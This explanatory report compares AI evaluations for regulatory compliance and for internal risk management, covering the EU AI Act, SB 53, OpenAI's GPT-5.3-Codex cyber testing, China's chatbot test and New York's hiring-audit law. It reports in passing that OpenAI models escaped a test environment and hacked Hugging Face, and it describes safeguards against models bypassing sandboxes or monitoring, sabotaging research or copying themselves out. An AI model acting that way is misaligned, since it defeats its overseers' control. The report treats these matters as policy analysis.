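# Testing AI for regulatory enforcement and testing AI for internal risk management

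## Two reasons to test an AI system

An AI evaluation is a test or structured study of what an AI model or system can do, tends to do, or does once people use it. A model is the trained program, such as the one behind a chatbot. A system is the model plus the software, instructions and tools around it. AI companies evaluate their own products, and government agencies, universities and specialist testing firms also run evaluations.

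A regulator may want an evaluation to find out whether a company has met a legal duty, and can order changes or impose a fine if it has not. A company's safety staff may want one to find out what harm a new model could do, so that they can fix the model, restrict it or hold it back. Both might put the same questions to the same model and still disagree about how many questions are enough, who should ask them and what a good score proves.

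Developers also run evaluations to check that an update has not made a model worse, and buyers use them to rank rival products, as El Filali and Bedar (2026) note in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*. These uses mostly concern quality, so this report discusses them only where they involve harm or the law.

### The main kinds of evaluation

- A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a common scoring method, which lets testers compare models and repeat the measurement.
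- Red-teaming is an organised attempt to make a system misbehave, with testers playing the part of attackers.
- A human study measures what people do with the system's help, often against a group that works without it.
- An audit is a review of records, procedures and sometimes outputs against a list of criteria.
- Monitoring in use is the collection of evidence after release, for example from user complaints, incident reports and logs.

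Each kind of test has weaknesses. *The Law of Evaluation*, a law-journal article by Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026), explains that a benchmark score can overstate the ability of a model that saw the test questions during training, and that a benchmark can no longer distinguish between models once they all score close to full marks. The article also cites a 2023 study by the research organisation RAND that combined red-teaming with a comparison group. The study found that plans for a biological attack were no more viable when made with a language model's help than with internet access alone. That finding holds for the models of 2023 but is weak evidence about those of 2026, so anyone who relies on such a study has to keep repeating it.

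Each of these kinds of test can serve both purposes. For example, a regulator can use red-teaming to check whether a safeguard meets a legal standard, and a company can use it to look for weaknesses that no law covers.

### Compliance and risk management

A compliance evaluation tests whether a provider, the company that develops an AI model or system and places it on the market, has met a legal or other fixed requirement. The result must be yes or no, even when the underlying measurement is a percentage, because a regulator can fine a company for a breach but not for coming close to one.

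People run a risk-management evaluation to estimate what harm could occur and to choose a response, such as filtering the model's outputs, delaying its release, testing further or taking no action. The most useful result may be a harm that nobody had listed in advance.

In *Purpose of Evaluation* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on technology policy, drew a related distinction between checking a company's claims about its product and evaluating the product against criteria independent of those claims. It observed that checking claims suits yes-or-no findings, and that consumer protection law already offers remedies against false claims. Evaluations that use independent criteria can be as narrow as a check for unlawful discrimination or as broad as a review of every identified risk. This distinction differs slightly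 from the one between compliance and risk management, because a check for unlawful discrimination is a compliance evaluation whatever the company has claimed.

Some definitions of evaluation fit only one of these purposes. El Filali and Bedar adopt a definition under which evaluations give early warning that a model is nearing a capability threshold, meaning a level of dangerous ability. This suits risk management well but leaves out much ordinary legal checking. For example, since August 2026, EU law has required chatbots to tell users that they are talking to a machine. An inspector could test this by opening a thousand conversations and counting the disclosures, but that test would fall outside the definition because it doesn't measure dangerous ability.

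El Filali and Bedar are more helpful on how evaluation relates to risk assessment. Risk assessment lists possible harms, estimates how likely and severe they are, and sets out what the organisation will accept. Evaluation provides evidence about whether failures happen, how often, and under what conditions. A risk-management evaluation needs to be combined with a risk assessment, because a failure rate alone does not show how much harm would follow. In a compliance evaluation, the legal requirement supplies part of this assessment, since lawmakers have already decided what is unacceptable.

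### Article 92 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, provides for both purposes in a single paragraph of *Article 92*. That paragraph covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and gives powers to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their providers.

Under Article 92(1)(a), the AI Office may evaluate a model to assess whether the provider complies with the Act, if the information it has already demanded from the provider is insufficient. Under Article 92(1)(b), it may evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, which are risks of large-scale harm from the most capable general-purpose models. It may do so in particular after a formal alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it.

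Point (a) covers every general-purpose model, but the AI Office can use it only when documents have not settled whether the provider complies. Point (b) covers only models with systemic risk, but the AI Office can use it without first finding the provider's documents insufficient or suspecting a breach. The two powers are otherwise almost the same. In both cases, the AI Office must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission may appoint independent experts and request access to the model, and it must state the purpose of the request.

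So the same evaluator can test for either purpose. Officials could test one model because they suspect a breach of the law and another because they fear an attack on the power grid. The distinction matters because a provider can do everything the law requires and still release a model with a danger that nobody foresaw, which falls under point (b). A provider can also break the law with a fairly harmless model, for example by failing to publish the required summary of its training data.

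An evaluator does not need enforcement powers. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has no regulation to enforce. According to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, by May 2026 the institute had tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview directly, while the European Commission still had no access to it. A company can also run a compliance evaluation on itself, and it is sensible to do so before the regulator does.

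### One test for both purposes

A single test often serves both purposes, and the EU's Code of Practice makes this routine. Providers of general-purpose models can use the Code, which is voluntary, to show that they meet their duties for those models. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on the most capable models.

Suppose a company that has signed the Code tests a new model on 40 hacking tasks, and the model completes 12. The company's safety framework, its published rules on which results trigger which safeguards, requires stronger protection once a model completes 20. For risk management, this result is reassuring, and the company may decide that its present safeguards are sufficient.

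The company then reports the same result to the AI Office, normally by the day the model goes on the market. The report must describe how the company ran and scored the test and how it tried to draw out the model's full ability, which testers call elicitation. It must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

The AI Office uses the number differently, to judge whether the company tested properly and acted on what it found. A company whose model scored 12 could be in breach if the testers made a weak attempt and the model could have completed 25, while a company whose model scored 30 could be fully compliant if it reported the score honestly and put adequate safeguards in place before release.

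### False passes and false fails

Any test can pass a system that breaks the requirement (a false pass) or fail one that meets it (a false fail). In risk management, the requirement may be the company's own threshold, in which case a false pass means treating a dangerous model as safe enough.

Suppose a rule allows a chatbot to give a forbidden answer to at most 1% of a certain class of requests. The tester sends 100 requests and passes only chatbots that make no mistakes. A chatbot with a true error rate of 2% breaks the rule but has about a 13% chance of passing (0.98^100). A chatbot with a true error rate of 0.5% obeys the rule but has about a 39% chance of making at least one mistake and failing.

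If the tester allows one mistake, the lawful chatbot's chance of failing falls to about 9%, but the unlawful one's chance of passing rises to about 40%. Changing the pass mark reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the tester needs more requests or a better test to reduce both.

How to make that trade-off depends on the purpose of the test. A false fail is serious for an enforcement agency, because the agency could fine a company that has done nothing wrong and then lose in court. EU procedure reflects this. Under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings in writing and can see the documents those findings rely on.

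In risk management, passing a dangerous model is usually a worse error than failing a safe one. Suppose a company judges that releasing a dangerous model without extra safeguards would be 50 times as bad as adding safeguards that turn out to be needless. If the safeguards work, the company should add them whenever it thinks the model has more than a 1 in 51 chance, or about 2%, of being dangerous. But a regulator could not fairly fine a company based on a 2% chance that it had broken the law.

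The Code applies the same logic to risk. Signatories must build a safety margin into their decisions to allow for weak elicitation, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people get around.

False fails do harm in risk management too. For example, a filter that blocks dangerous biology may also block a medical researcher. The company also loses money when a release is delayed, while other people bear much of the harm from a false pass, so it may weigh the two errors more leniently than the public would like. This is one good reason for the Code to make companies explain their safety margins to the AI Office.

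Enforcement does not always favour the provider. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission may keep a model off the market before it opens proceedings, and the evidence need only appear at first sight to show an infringement. The regulator then accepts a higher risk of wrongly failing a model to avoid wrongly passing one.

### How testing became a legal matter

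Researchers and companies tested AI systems before the law required it. In machine learning, evaluation traditionally meant benchmarking. In 2023 seven leading AI companies promised the US government to red-team their generative models for risks to society and national security, although, as Ho and colleagues point out, the commitments did not define red-teaming. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks the same year. President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to require developers of certain high-risk models to share their red-teaming results, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

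The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them by standardised, state-of-the-art methods, but does not specify the methods. The Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, fills in some of the detail. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.

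The AI Office's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, as the Commission announced in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Fines for providers of general-purpose models can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applicants, will apply from 2 December 2027. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives 2 August 2028 as the date for high-risk systems inside regulated products.

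The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. In early December, a Commission spokesperson said it had so far sent OpenAI and Anthropic only requests for information over recent safety incidents (Bloomberg, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). Campaign groups want the Commission to be ready to go further, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

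| | Compliance evaluation | Risk-management evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has this provider met its duty? | What could go wrong, and what should we do? |
| Test | Keeps to what the rule requires | Searches widely and changes as testers learn |
| Tester | A regulator, an expert it appoints, or the provider checking itself | The provider, an outside tester, a government institute, or the AI Office under Article 92(1)(b) |
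| Decision | Close the case, order a correction or impose a fine | Release, add safeguards, delay, withdraw or test again |
| Meaning of a pass | The evidence does not show a breach of this requirement | Testers did not find an unacceptable risk with the methods and effort they used |

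## Turning a legal duty or a risk into a question a test can answer

An evaluation starts from a claim that its result could contradict. "This chatbot tells users in its first message that they are talking to a machine" is such a claim, because an inspector could find a conversation in which it does not. "This chatbot is safe" is not, because no single result would prove it wrong. A usable claim specifies the system, the behaviour and the conditions, and gives a rate if the behaviour varies. Testers take the claim from a legal text in a compliance evaluation, but in a risk-management evaluation they have to build it from an account of how harm could come about.

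### Three kinds of legal duty

An outcome duty requires a stated result, which makes it the easiest kind to test. For example, an EU rule requires that people be told when they are talking to a chatbot. The rule makes an exception where this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed person, so the inspector has to decide before testing which conversations count. One conversation that clearly counts and lacks the disclosure is evidence of a breach, whereas a thousand correct ones show only that failures are rare in the sort of conversation the inspector tried. Some outcome duties include a number, as China's minimum pass rates for chatbots do, which leaves the tester less to decide.

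A process duty requires a procedure to be carried out, whatever the result. Article 55 of the AI Act consists mostly of such duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, and carry out and document adversarial testing. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure.

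The article does not specify a score, so the claim to test is about the company, for example that before release it tried to make the model misbehave, used methods that were current at the time and kept a record. Most of the evidence consists of dated test plans, logs and the report to the AI Office. A new test of the model helps only indirectly, for example if an outside expert quickly gets it to do something the company had reported it could not do.

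"Adequate" and "state of the art" are open to dispute. An investigator has to choose the date that the standard applies to, because a method that was current in 2024 may be obsolete in December 2026. The investigator also needs something to compare the provider with, such as what rival providers were doing at the time.

A duty of truth requires a company's public statements to be accurate, so testers can check the company's own claim. In 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, brought such a case against Workado, a company that sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to the FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), Workado claimed over 98% accuracy across all types of text from programs such as ChatGPT and Claude. Testing found that accuracy was around 53% for non-academic AI-generated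 text, compared with the 50% expected from a coin toss.

A small sample is enough to detect a gap that wide. In tests of 100 texts each, a detector that was 98% accurate would classify at least 94 texts correctly more than 99% of the time.

The wording of the advertisement also determined which texts the test should include. The FTC alleged that the model behind the detector was trained to classify only academic writing, while Workado's customers submitted marketing copy. If Workado had advertised 98% accuracy on student essays, a poor score on blog posts would not have contradicted that claim.

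The complaint also alleged that Workado had no competent and reliable evidence for its figure when it published it. An investigator can establish that by asking for the company's file, without running the detector. A company that guessed a number and happened to be right would still be at fault. Workado settled, so no court weighed the evidence. The Federal Trade Commission approved the final order 3–0, on 28 August 2025 according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. The order bars Workado from advertising how well its detectors work unless it has evidence for the claim at the time.

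### From a harm to a threshold

A company's safety staff have no statute from which to derive the claim they test. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how developers usually proceed. They list the ways a model could cause harm and design proxy tasks, which are safer or simpler substitutes for the harmful act. They then try to get the model to do those tasks and, if it can, take some action, such as holding back the release.

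OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, is a good example because the company published most of the steps. OpenAI took the harm from its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which covers "severe harm", meaning death or grave injury to thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. In cybersecurity, the framework rates a model "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and use of vulnerabilities that matter in practice.

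That definition is still too broad to test. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report published with the model, the company looked at past cyber incidents that had caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from end to end, and working consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid discovery. OpenAI then matched a benchmark to each skill.

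| Skill | Proxy test | What counts as success | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and using exploits | Professional-level hacking puzzles with a hidden string to retrieve | Solving the puzzle within 12 attempts | Level with its successor | Level with its predecessor |
| Consistency | 34 real flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | Solving the task in a single attempt | 87% | 90% |
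| End-to-end attacks | 15 simulated networks (Cyber Range) | At least one success in 16 attempts | 53% | 80% |

The tests use different success rules because they answer different questions. A model that solves a task on 20% of its attempts has a 93% chance of solving it at least once in 12 attempts (1 − 0.8^12), so it would look strong on the puzzles and weak on the consistency test. Both results would be right, since twelve attempts suit the question of whether a patient attacker could ever get the model to work, while a single attempt is better for judging whether it works reliably enough to run unattended.

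The last step is choosing a threshold. For automated tests such as these, OpenAI sets "indicative thresholds" in advance, which are scores suggesting that a model may have reached the capability. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first of its models to pass all three. OpenAI considered passing them necessary but not sufficient for a High rating, because CVE-Bench covers only web applications and the simulated networks had no defenders trying to disrupt the attack. Irregular, an outside security firm, also tested the model on its own multi-stage attack scenarios, and the model solved none.

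OpenAI found no definitive evidence of High capability but could not rule it out, so it applied the High safeguards as a precaution. That was sensible risk management, but a regulator could not have imposed a fine based on such uncertain evidence.

### How SB 53 makes a company's own rules binding

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires companies to follow certain processes and to be truthful, and lets them write much of the content of both duties. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, counting affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

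Such a company must write, publish, implement and comply with a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including how it sets capability thresholds, what safeguards it applies when a model reaches them, how it uses outside testers, and how it manages catastrophic risk from its own internal use of its models. Catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

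The duty of truth forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, or about whether the company is following its framework. Statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds are exempt. The exemption covers only statements, so a company that fails to follow its framework because it sincerely misread it cannot use this defence. Penalties depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them.

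The legislature left the substance of the plans to the companies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in its analysis of an earlier draft that the bill did not prescribe any particular standards for them. The enforcement question is therefore whether a company did what it said it would, and an investigator needs the company's own document to know what to test.

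### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

Within days of the release, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. The accusation depended on the row for High capability in cybersecurity in a table in the Preparedness Framework.

| Column | Contents of the row |
|---|---|
| Capability threshold | The model removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations |
| Associated risk | More, and more automated, cyberattacks. Also, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control of every other risk |
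| Safeguards | High-standard security controls; safeguards against misuse for external deployment; safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal deployment; help with cyberdefence |

Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as those needed for a cyberattack, without human direction. Safeguards against misalignment are measures against a model acting on its own in ways its developer doesn't want, for example by sabotaging research or copying itself out of the company's systems.

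*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project argued OpenAI had rated GPT-5.3-Codex High without putting the misalignment safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. It said it was confident it had complied with the law, but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It had included a note in the system card explaining what it had meant.

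The text supports the Midas Project's reading. The phrase "in conjunction with" appears in the risk column, and the safeguards column has no such condition. The drafters could have added one there, since that column limits misuse safeguards to external deployment and misalignment safeguards to large-scale internal deployment. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post published ten months before the dispute, also said that High cyber capability would trigger misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal use, although it added "probably".

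OpenAI's reading has some basis. The column heading describes its contents as "guidelines", and a separate table in the Preparedness Framework lists a misalignment safeguards report as a possible response when a model has both long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. That entry would be redundant for cybersecurity if a High cyber rating were enough by itself.

OpenAI's inconsistent handling of doubt is a more awkward problem. It rated the model High in cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated autonomy as absent because its tests had not shown it. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that it had no robust evaluations for long-range autonomy and was relying on substitutes. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. If OpenAI had applied its cybersecurity standard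 to autonomy, it would probably have needed the safeguards even under its own reading of the requirement.

Even on the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could have complied. The framework lists a model's inability to act autonomously among the claims that can support a case against misalignment risk, so the company could have made that case in a formal safeguards report. Relying on monitoring instead would have been hard. The system card described monitoring of all internal use of the model through standard tools, but the monitoring took place after the use, and OpenAI accepted that this would not be adequate for such a report.

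There is no known finding on the complaint. The Attorney General's office told Nolan in February that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a separate incident in July, in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) described a case based on public nuisance and unfair business practices.

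### Does the law reward vague frameworks?

If OpenAI had left the misalignment safeguards out of its framework, the Midas Project would have had no complaint. It is harder to prove that a company broke a promise of "appropriate safeguards" than a promise that names them, so a law that holds companies to their own words seems to penalise those that are precise. It may also penalise caution, since the disputed row applied because OpenAI chose to rate the model High without firm evidence.

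Some frameworks are loose. The LessWrong post called the Preparedness Framework's standard for High safeguards "super vague", because it requires only that they "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which a company could claim of almost any safeguards. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, now its designated framework under SB 53, is even less specific. Its cybersecurity tiers describe levels of ability in terms close to the older framework's, but do not list the safeguards each tier triggers. The document is undated, so it is unclear whether it applied in February. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones and to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. Neither example proves that SB 53 caused the loosening, since companies had other reasons to want flexibility.

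Several features of the law reduce the incentive to write a vague framework. A framework that omits any of the ten required topics breaches the law, however carefully the company follows the rest. A company also cannot compensate for a vague framework with strong public claims about safety, because the duty to be truthful covers those claims too. Most importantly, SB 53 lets a company amend its framework. OpenAI could have changed the disputed row before releasing the model and published its reasons, as the Midas Project said it should have. The company's legal risk came from leaving a precise rule in place while following a different one.

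That freedom to amend is a weakness. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a coming model, Astra, might have reached "Critical", the level above High. For Critical cyber capability, the 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused some training, tightened its controls and announced that it would revise the framework. The revision may well be an improvement, but SB 53 lets a company rewrite its own rule just when the rule becomes burdensome, provided that it explains the change within 30 days.

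The penalties are too small to explain much. The maximum for one violation is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company covered, although several violations could add up. Violations are also unlikely to be detected. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the law for providing no systematic way to verify compliance and leaving the state to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and its own suspicions. The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint came about because OpenAI published both its rule and its rating, and a company that published less would have given outsiders less evidence.

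So the argument is right about the direction of the incentive but probably overstates its size. Lawmakers can remedy this by setting some duties themselves, so that a company cannot escape them by drafting its framework carefully. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require companies to monitor models for potentially serious incidents during training and evaluation. That duty would bind every large developer, whatever its framework contained.

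### Stating the assumptions

Another remedy is to make companies spell out what their tests take for granted. Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, proposed this in 2024. When a company argues that its model is safe because it failed the proxy tasks, they point out, it relies on at least three assumptions:

- The evaluators have thought of all the ways in which the model could cause harm.
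- A model that fails the proxy task could not do the dangerous one either.
- The testers drew out everything the model can do.

Seven more assumptions apply when a company uses today's model to predict the next one. One is that, as developers spend more computing power on training, warning signs will appear early enough for testers to catch them before the dangerous ability arrives. Barnett and Thiergart propose that the law require developers to publish and justify such assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the justifications. Development would stop if the tests revealed unacceptable danger or the justifications were inadequate.

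OpenAI's cybersecurity test for GPT-5.3-Codex, for example, assumes that a model needs all three skills to be dangerous. The evidence for this is a set of past incidents, most or all of which human attackers presumably carried out. A model may not need the same skills, since it could make up for poor consistency by running thousands of cheap attempts at once if it did not need to avoid detection. Barnett and Thiergart argue more generally that models may cause harm in inhuman ways that bypass the proxy. If a company writes such an assumption down, critics can challenge it directly without having to show that the model is dangerous.

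A written assumption is also useful to an enforcement agency. "Our substitute tests are good enough to detect long-range autonomy" is a narrower claim than "we complied with our framework", and an expert could check it by comparing the substitutes with longer, more realistic tasks. OpenAI published the limitations of each cybersecurity benchmark and admitted that its autonomy tests were weak, but it offered little justification beyond the judgement of its own experts.

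Barnett and Thiergart largely acknowledge a serious difficulty with their proposal. They think companies may be able to justify the three assumptions for misuse, where evaluators can compare themselves with human attackers, but they see no clear way to justify any of the three for models acting on their own. A regulator who applied their rule strictly would therefore have to stop the development of the most capable models. Barnett and Thiergart would accept this, but few governments have been willing to order it. A regulator unwilling to stop development would have to approve weak justifications, and companies would learn to produce them.

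Disclosure also has drawbacks. A full list of the attacks a company has considered may show attackers which ones it has missed, and Barnett and Thiergart would let companies withhold such details from the public. Companies also cannot disclose assumptions that nobody has noticed. If the law treats each published assumption as a promise, companies will have a reason to write fewer and vaguer ones, just as they have with safety frameworks. A legislature could reduce that problem by setting the questions itself and penalising missing or dishonest answers, while letting companies answer "we do not know".

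## Tests whose method is set by rule

A government can write a test into its rules instead of letting companies choose their own. The rules can specify what to measure, how many cases to test, which formula to use and what score a company must reach. China has specified all of these for chatbots and similar services, while New York City has specified a formula for hiring software but no required score.

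### Why enforcement favours a fixed method

If an inspector spends two days trying to get forbidden answers out of one company's chatbot and ten days on a rival's, the rival's will probably give more of them even if the two are equally safe. The rival could then fairly object to a fine. It would not have that objection if the rules fixed the number of questions, how to choose them and how to score the answers.

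Companies also need to know in advance what counts as a breach. If the method is public, a company can run the test and fix any problems before release, and it can't complain that the regulator invented the standard afterwards. The questions can stay secret, just as learner drivers know what an examiner will look for but not the route. They probably should stay secret, since a developer could train its model on published questions.

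A court or a second laboratory may want to repeat the test. Chatbots often answer the same question differently on different tries, so the second tester can expect a similar failure rate but not identical answers. Getting a similar rate requires the same questions, settings and scoring guide. If one grader treats a vague answer about drug doses as unsafe and another doesn't, their rates will differ however many questions the testers ask.

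A company's safety staff have less use for a fixed method than a regulator does. Nobody appeals against their findings, and a tester who sees something odd should pursue it, even if that means abandoning the remaining planned tests.

Legally required tests of AI models are still rare. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied twenty jurisdictions that host no developer of the most advanced models. Outside the EU, they found none that requires model developers by law to evaluate their models. The EU does, but Article 55 of the AI Act does not set the method.

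### China's test for generative AI services

In February 2024 China's national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), which includes a test that companies could use when they filed a generative AI service with the authorities. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, kept the same pass rates and has been in force since 1 November 2025 (translated in State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, *Cybersecurity Technology*, 2025). The "T" marks a recommended standard, which companies do not have to follow unless another rule or an official procedure makes them. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people.

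The provider first writes a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, covering every language and medium that the service supports. The questions must cover 31 risks, which fall into five groups:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state or promoting violence
- nine kinds of discrimination
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets
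- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation or breach of privacy
- two kinds of inaccurate or unhelpful answer in sensitive uses such as medical advice.

Each risk in the first two groups needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. These minimums account for 1,130 questions, and the provider can distribute the other 870 as it likes. The provider must update the question bank at least once a month.

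Testers then draw at least 1,000 questions at random, put them to the model and read the answers. They repeat the check with software that looks for keywords or classifies text. An answer passes if it contains none of the 31 risks. Two more question banks test whether the model refuses the questions it should.

| What the tester checks | Smallest bank | Smallest sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
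| Unsafe content in answers | 2,000 questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 questions | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 questions | 300 questions | At most 5% refused |

The last row prevents a provider from passing with a chatbot that refuses nearly everything. Such a chatbot would do perfectly on the first two checks but fail the third, which allows at most 15 refusals out of 300 questions. The questions it must answer include some on China's political system, history and national heroes, so it cannot refuse every political question.

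The main text of the 2025 standard requires the 90% rate. The question counts and the two refusal rates were in the main text of the 2024 document, but the 2025 standard includes them only in an appendix marked "for reference". This gives a provider some room to argue for a different method.

#### What a score of 90% can hide

The pass mark applies to all 31 risks together, so a model can do very badly on a few of them and still pass. If a bank has exactly 2,000 questions and 20 are on breaches of privacy, a chatbot that failed all 20 would lose about one percentage point. If it instead failed every question on three kinds of discrimination, with 50 questions each, and got the rest right, its expected score would be 92.5%. A company's safety staff would want a separate score for each risk, which they can calculate from the same answers with almost no extra work.

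The standard also does not make the test equally hard for everyone, because providers write their own questions. A score of 92% on mild questions may mean less than 88% on harsh ones, even though only the 92% passes.

The list of risks also reflects what the Chinese government wants from a chatbot. Several items are political, so a high score partly measures compliance with censorship. The 2024 document told providers to pay close attention to models that might deceive people, copy or modify themselves, write malware or help to create biological or chemical weapons. But its list of 31 risks doesn't name these dangers, and it sets no questions or pass rate for them.

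#### How the results reach the regulator

Under TC260's 2024 document, a provider could run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency, and it submitted the report when it filed the service. For each requirement, the report had to state whether the service conformed, did not conform or the requirement did not apply. If the provider ran the assessment itself, the report had to be signed by at least the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the safety assessment and the person who checked its legality, though one person could sign in two of these roles.

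A provider that failed an item could still continue by explaining the failure, proving that another measure was just as safe, or describing its plan for meeting the requirement. The report would then conclude that the service partially met the requirements. The document gave officials a reference for judging a service but did not specify what they should do with a partial result, so in practice the score is one piece of evidence in an official file. The 2025 standard is stricter about individual items, which are either compliant or non-compliant, and it states that it supports filing and registration.

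### New York City's audit of hiring tools

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using software to screen people for jobs or promotion unless the software has had a bias audit within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results on its website. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since July 2023.

The department's rules, in Rules of the City of New York's *§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, prescribe the arithmetic. The auditor calculates the share of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the share for the most-selected group. The result is the impact ratio. Auditors do this for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of them. Here is an invented example:

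| | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 500 | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Women | 400 | 120 | 30% | 0.75 |

US federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring practice disadvantages a group, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. The women's ratio of 0.75 is below that line, but Local Law 144 lets an employer keep using the tool if it publishes this table and the other details the rules require. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection confirms in its guidance for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law requires no specific action on the results. It also warns that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply, so a published ratio of 0.75 could still cause the employer legal trouble.

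Missing data can change the ratio considerably. Suppose the tool also assessed 100 people whose sex the employer did not record. The rules exclude them from the calculation, although the audit must state how many there were. If all 100 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 24% and their ratio 0.60. If it selected all of them, the rate would be 44%, higher than the men's. Neither extreme is likely, but a reader cannot tell from the published ratio of 0.75 where between them the true ratio falls.

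Some tools score each applicant, and the employer chooses the cut-off. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median of all applicants, which may be far from the employer's cut-off. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply and 250 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 50 applicants and 40 of them are men, women get interviews at a quarter of the men's rate, but the impact ratio in the audit is still 1.00.

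The city fixed the formula but left much else to auditors and employers. The department does not keep a list of approved auditors, require statistical significance or set requirements for the artificial "test data" that an auditor may use when real data are scarce. One worked example in its rules includes an impact ratio of 0.33, based on a comparison of 12 Asian women with 16 Hispanic or Latino men.

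### Who complied with the New York law?

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 students check 391 employers to see how easily a job applicant could find the required documents. The students found audit reports from 18 employers, just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13.

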